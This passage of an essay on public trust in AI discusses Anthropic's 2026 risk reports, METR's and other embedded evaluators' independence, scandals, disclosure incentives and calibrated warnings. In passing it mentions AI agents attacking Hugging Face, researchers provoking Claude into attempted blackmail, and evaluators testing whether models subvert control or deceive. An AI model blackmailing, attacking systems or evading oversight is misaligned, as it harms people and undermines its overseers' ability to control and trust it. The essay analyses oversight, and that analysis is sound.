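In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which it had failed to notice at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought better of the company afterwards. In *Anthropic Risk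 Report*, he writes that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them all, though he adds that it might be silently omitting the worst. This is one reader's reaction, but it is what we would expect if an admission against a company's interest is better evidence of honesty than another reassurance.

Anthropic's public wording was less candid than its private wording about whether AI had doubled the pace at which its models improve, which is a threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that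 it was plausible the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at progress that the company observes or expects to be twice as fast as before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted material.

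Five days after METR's review, Anthropic itself declared the threshold met, in a filing for investors quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An earlier version of the filing had said that Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently, so METR may have had little to do with the timing.

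The public version of the August report resembles the British statements about beef in that both left out a qualification. Officials who said beef was safe often omitted the condition that this depended on, and the company published "not yet by a factor of 2" without mentioning a doubt it had written down. The August report was not a false reassurance in the same sense, though, because nobody has come to harm and METR accepted the main conclusion about risk. An outsider had also seen the doubt and could tell people about it within three months, while the British public waited years to hear that scientists had changed their minds about BSE.

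### How independent the evaluators are

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, a reasonable concern that safety advocates might share. But readers can see METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them, so they now have to trust METR where they once had to trust Anthropic.

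Whether they should depends on how independent METR is. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff and close ties to the people it evaluates, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its supervisors to leave.

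These objections describe METR's formal powers fairly well, but they do less to explain its behaviour. An evaluator that was only protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to have faulted one report in May and disputed the threshold in another in November. The terms have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of METR's review of another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic didn't change a conclusion or remove a word, but outsiders can't learn much from a favourable review if they would never have seen an unfavourable one. Anthropic gave up the veto under the arrangement it announced in October. Six METR employees now work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the company can require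 redactions only of certain sensitive findings.

The 737 MAX shows why access matters as much as independence. The FAA had full legal authority over Boeing but missed the danger because it relied on Boeing's employees for information. METR, by contrast, has no legal authority but has unusually deep access at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's narrower programme

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour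 in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules for Apollo, which are stricter than an employee's would be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is valuable because readers then know when information is missing.

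Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz has a separate concern about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than a judge.

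The programme, which no law required, gives outsiders more information than they had before. But it falls short of what Altman promised in September, and that promise may matter more than the programme itself, because broken promises hindered the recovery of trust in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues. OpenAI can still keep its word by widening access later. If it doesn't, it will have damaged its credibility with the people who follow its safety claims most closely.

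### Whether outside checks change public trust

Nobody appears to have measured how these evaluations affect public trust. In the surveys, large majorities favour independent safety standards, but respondents weren't asked whether they had heard of METR or would believe it. NPR credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of the risks, but people can be aware of a risk without trusting whoever describes it, and more awareness could easily lower trust in the companies.

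Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's November report persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. He finds this puzzling because the companies had been saying much the same for months. It would make sense if those people had discounted the companies' warnings as marketing but believed METR because it was independent and had no financial stake. The earlier calculation about a source's honesty would predict this. But the evidence is a blogger's impression of a small and unusually well-informed audience.

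The general public may react differently. If people treat human evaluators as they treated the AI that caught a course adviser's mistake, METR's criticisms could make Anthropic look worse than a rival that allows no outside evaluation, without earning METR any trust. That would punish Anthropic for being open, and the distrust would be misplaced, because the rival may have problems that outsiders don't know about.

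Evaluators can also lose public trust if their assurances prove wrong. METR has publicly agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. If a serious accident proved such a judgement wrong, people would have reason to ask whether METR had been careless or too close to the company, and they couldn't tell from a report whose main evidence they had never seen. METR has disclosed a smaller failure of its own, reporting in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models. A wrong assurance from one evaluator would also damage trust in the others, especially if people come to rely on only a few.

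## What developers, regulators and safety advocates can do

People who give advice about public trust in AI have different goals. Some want to protect trust because they fear that people will otherwise miss out on useful systems. Others want people to trust only the systems that deserve it. Some political scientists see a benefit in scandals, because after a scandal governments pass laws that companies would normally block.

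### The cost of distrust

Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 1,000 people a year if they did all the driving in a large city, and robotaxis cause 80% fewer serious injuries over the same distance. If distrust holds robotaxis to 10% of the driving when they could do 30%, the city has 160 extra serious injuries every year. Nobody can identify these victims and legislators won't hold hearings about them, so the public overlooks this harm more easily than the harm from trusting AI too much.

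In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, who teaches AI courses through DeepLearning.AI, predicts that distrust will slow adoption, block worthwhile projects and encourage laws that hamper development. He cites an Edelman survey in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. In China, 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. Ng partly blames leading AI companies, which he says have frightened people by comparing their technology to nuclear weapons. He advises developers to stop hyping both benefits and dangers and to be "genuinely worthy of trust".

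Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic has issued many such warnings, disagrees about the cause. In an August post quoted by Willison (2026), he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, and says people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He doesn't expect marketing to help, since he says most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he writes, and he concedes that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises.

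The surveys don't fully support either of them. Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came when people first tried ChatGPT, and expectations of harm in daily life barely changed after the 2026 warnings about rogue agents, which counts against Ng's explanation. But better products don't necessarily restore trust in their makers. Anthropic could help cure a cancer and people could still suspect it of withholding information.

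The argument that distrust does harm is correct but incomplete. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to justify playing down a risk, as British officials did when they feared a panic over beef.

### O'Neill's alternative

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk she gave at Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", not simply more trust. She points out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. People should ask whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She would trust one teacher she knows to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She also objects to talk of "rebuilding" trust, because other people give it. All a company can do is be trustworthy and offer evidence of it that people can use.

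Her example of such evidence is the shop where she buys socks, which takes them back without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any harm its systems cause. Senator Josh Hawley would require companies to pay. At a hearing on rogue AI, he summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu, 2026). Such a law would give people a reason to rely on AI products, but it would reveal less about a company's honesty than a voluntary promise would.

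O'Neill doubts that more oversight will help. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that trust has declined over the same decades in which institutions became more accountable, partly because their reports are no use to ordinary people. Elsewhere she says that polls show little evidence of a decline, so there may be less to explain. Her point about reports holds even if trust has not declined. A long technical safety report can be accurate and still leave most readers unable to judge the company that wrote it. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her Reith Lectures for the BBC, she says that openness ends secrecy but may not limit deception.

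People often misread good evidence, like the parents who rejected a mostly accurate chatbot after a few strange mistakes. A company that does everything O'Neill asks may therefore still lose customers to a rival that only looks reassuring. Her aim is still better, because a company that pursues trust directly can succeed by misleading people.

### Whether scandals do good

Careless companies have no reason to supply the evidence O'Neill wants, and they can lobby against laws that would require it. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals overcome this resistance by informing people and angering them at the same time. Lee gives an American example in an interview with Simon, *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*. About 200 food-safety bills had died in Congress before the writer Upton Sinclair exposed the meat industry. Beef sales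 then fell by half, and Congress passed a law within months.

Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) describes a similar history for Europe's data protection law. In June 2013 the bill was at risk of failing because of more than 3,000 amendments. Days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance of ordinary people's data. In March 2014, only ten members of the European Parliament voted against the bill.

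*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested how reading about a scandal affects voters' support for regulating technology companies. The researchers surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States twice. During the second survey, some participants read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Others read a neutral article about a retailer. Among those who read about the scandal, strong support for regulation rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% among progressives. Compared with the neutral article, the scandal raised support in all four countries, by between 0.10 and 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't survey people a third time, so the increase may have been brief.

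If regulation then makes later systems safer, a scandal could lead to better-founded trust, as the thalidomide scandal did for the American drug regulator. Many scandals lead to no reform, though. Prospect cites the revelation that Exxon had misled the public about climate change, which had no visible effect on American climate policy. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed weak regulation. The magazine notes that the best examples of scandals leading to reform are at least ten years old, from a time when news audiences were less divided.

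New rules don't necessarily prevent the next scandal either. In *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017) examined more than 2,000 corporate scandals in 26 countries since 1800. Regulation tended to follow scandals, but it also tended to come before further ones, possibly because firms move into areas the rules don't cover. In their 2018 journal article, *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, they also suggest that people may need explicit rules to recognise misconduct as scandalous. If so, part of the increase in scandals after regulation comes from better detection.

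The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how slowly legislation can move after a scandal. That month, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By late September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and a Republican objection soon blocked another safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The White House settled for voluntary measures, including outside assessments of models (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*). In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would each let a new regulator block dangerous models.

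The attack wasn't the only cause. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to one group of senators, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated their bill. Giving up a job is a sacrifice, which makes the accompanying warning easier to believe. It would be wrong for safety advocates to hope for a scandal, but they can have a workable bill ready when one comes, as the supporters of Europe's data law did.

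### Early promises and first users

Developers decide how much to promise long before any incident. Rapid promotion brings in money and more users, who help find faults. Hype attracted much of the funding for early gene therapy research. But if the system falls short, the broken promise may do more lasting damage to trust than the failure itself, as in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues.

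Developers who make modest claims avoid that damage, but they may lose sales to rivals who exaggerate, and modesty doesn't guarantee trust later. Most American drivers feared self-driving cars from the beginning and still do. A reasonable compromise is for developers to promote a product energetically but promise only what customers can check. Regulators can protect these developers by acting against rivals whose safety claims lack evidence.

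A limited release can build trust if it includes sceptics, but volunteers are usually confident already. A robotaxi company could instead hold a lottery among residents who say they would never ride in one, give the winners ten free rides, and ask both winners and losers about their trust a year later. This would reach the people most affected by the hot stove effect and, unlike polls, provide a fair comparison. The company would have to wait until its cars were good, because a serious early error may reduce reliance for a long time. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos had a different purpose and does little for doubters, who hear that the model is powerful but can't try it.

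### One incident, disclosed or concealed

Suppose an AI system renews prescriptions for clinics. An engineer finds that a software update doubled the dose for 40 patients, two of whom ended up in hospital. The company fixes the fault within a day, and no one outside the company has noticed.

The table uses the earlier calculation about a source's honesty to compare, roughly, how strongly people would believe the company when it says that its next system is safe. In this example, people start out 80% sure that the company is honest. Before any safety claim, they give its next system a 50% chance of being safe, or 40% if they know about the dosing error. As before, they think a dishonest company is ten times as likely as an honest one to cover up an error.

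| What the company does | Belief that the next system is safe |
|---|---|
| Discloses the error and gets no credit for honesty | 74% |
| Discloses it, and people think an honest company is twice as likely to do so | 81% |
| Conceals it, and nobody finds out | 81% |
| Conceals it, and the story comes out | 48% |

Even if people give the company no credit for honesty, disclosing the error leaves it better off on average when the chance of exposure is above about 22%. If ten employees know about the error and each has a 3% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of exposure is 26% in the first year and 60% within three years. If people do give credit for honesty, the company loses nothing by disclosing.

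The numbers are invented, and real people are less consistent. A manager who plans to leave in six months may see the choice differently, because someone else will be in charge when the story breaks. The 81% that follows a successful cover-up is overtrust, which people hold only because they don't know about the error. The cover-up also leaves 38 patients unaware that they should see a doctor.

A good disclosure would reach the affected patients first, within hours. The public statement should explain what happened, how many people it affected, what the company still doesn't know and who outside the company will test the repair. Cruise lost its permit after it failed to disclose fully. Managers shouldn't judge the decision to disclose by the next day's headlines, since most of the benefit of the explanation in the firefighting game came later.

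Regulators can discourage concealment by punishing it more heavily than the original error and by protecting employees who report it. A legal duty to disclose errors would also stop silent companies from looking safer than candid ones. However, disclosure would then be weaker evidence of a company's honesty, because the law would require it.

### Outside checks and common standards

Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He supports a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

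Whether such auditors deserve trust will depend on what they can see and publish. O'Neill jokes that a manager's idea of a good auditor is one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away", and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to look for one like that. An embedded evaluator with the right to publish bad news is more useful, but a company that admits one voluntarily may look worse than a rival that admits nobody. Requiring every leading developer to admit one would remove that disadvantage.

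Common standards could also help people tell careful companies from careless ones. Without that information, careful companies suffer for other companies' offences, as in Tirole's model. A regulator could publish a few comparable facts about each developer, such as its number of serious incidents per million uses, how quickly it told the people affected, and whether an outsider confirmed the fix. Incident rates are fairer than totals because the most widely used system might have the most incidents even if it were the safest.

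Simple measures also have drawbacks. O'Neill criticises school league tables that are easy to read only because they treat all exam passes as equal. Incident rates would reward companies for hiding incidents or classifying them as minor, so they would work only if companies had to disclose incidents and submit to outside inspection. If one certificate proved wrong, that could also damage every company that held one.

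### Warnings that people can check

Some critics think AI companies should talk less about danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, notes that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made people think of crashes. But airlines can keep quiet about safety since public investigators report on accidents and regulators decide which planes may fly, and AI has much weaker equivalents. Ma reports that Amodei argues honesty about risk is no worse for public trust than ignoring it, and may be better. It isn't clear from the surveys whether he is right, but silence would leave people unprepared if the danger were real.

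Warnings should state probabilities, which improved people's decisions in the road-salting experiment. A warning about a model could say, for example, that there is a 20% chance of criminals using it to shut down a hospital within a year of its open release. A year without such an attack would not discredit that forecast. If someone issued ten independent warnings at 20% and those estimates were accurate, there would be an 11% chance that none came true. With 50 such warnings the chance would be almost zero, so people could eventually use a public list to identify a forecaster who exaggerates.

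A company that restricts its model should also say what evidence could show its warning to be wrong while the restriction is in place. For example, it could predict what will happen once anyone can download an equally capable model. It should also state the conditions that produced an alarming result. Ng complains that news coverage made attempted blackmail by Anthropic's Claude seem spontaneous, when skilled researchers had worked hard to provoke it. Careful warnings attract less attention than dramatic ones, and their probabilities will often be little better than informed guesses, but they still let people hold the forecaster to account.

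### When the next model is a different product

A model's trustworthiness may be a poor guide to its successor's. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions of four families of small open models for truthfulness, bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between versions, whereas chance alone would produce changes of about 2 points, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. On one test of truthfulness, the Qwen family scored 42.5%, then 51.3%, then 24.7%. Leading models are far larger and may be steadier, but a newer version isn't always better in every respect.

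Users can miss such changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling people about an update can help repair trust after a failure.

A sensible user would still count the old version's record but give it less weight. Suppose the old version succeeded 90 times in 100, and the new one fails five times in its first ten uses. Someone who counts all 110 results equally estimates the new version's reliability at 86%. Someone who gives the old results a tenth of their weight estimates it at 70%, and so notices the problem much sooner. Giving old results less weight also helps a developer whose old version was bad. If that version succeeded 50 times in 100 and the new one succeeds ten times in a row, the estimate rises to 75% with the reduced weight but only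 55% with equal weight.

Evidence about a company's honesty stays relevant longer than evidence about an old model's competence, because the same managers usually decide what to disclose about the new model. A competence failure should therefore matter less with each generation, but a cover-up should keep counting against the company until its leaders or rules change. Rapid progress also makes honesty more valuable, because users who get a new model every few months have little time to learn from experience and must rely more on what the company tells them.

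Evaluators can't easily keep up with new releases. METR published its evaluation of Anthropic's July models in November. Safety certificates should state the exact version, carry a date and expire when the developer replaces the model. Fully testing every release would cost money and could keep people on a faulty version while a safer one waited for approval. Regulators could allow urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards, unless the new version can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't.
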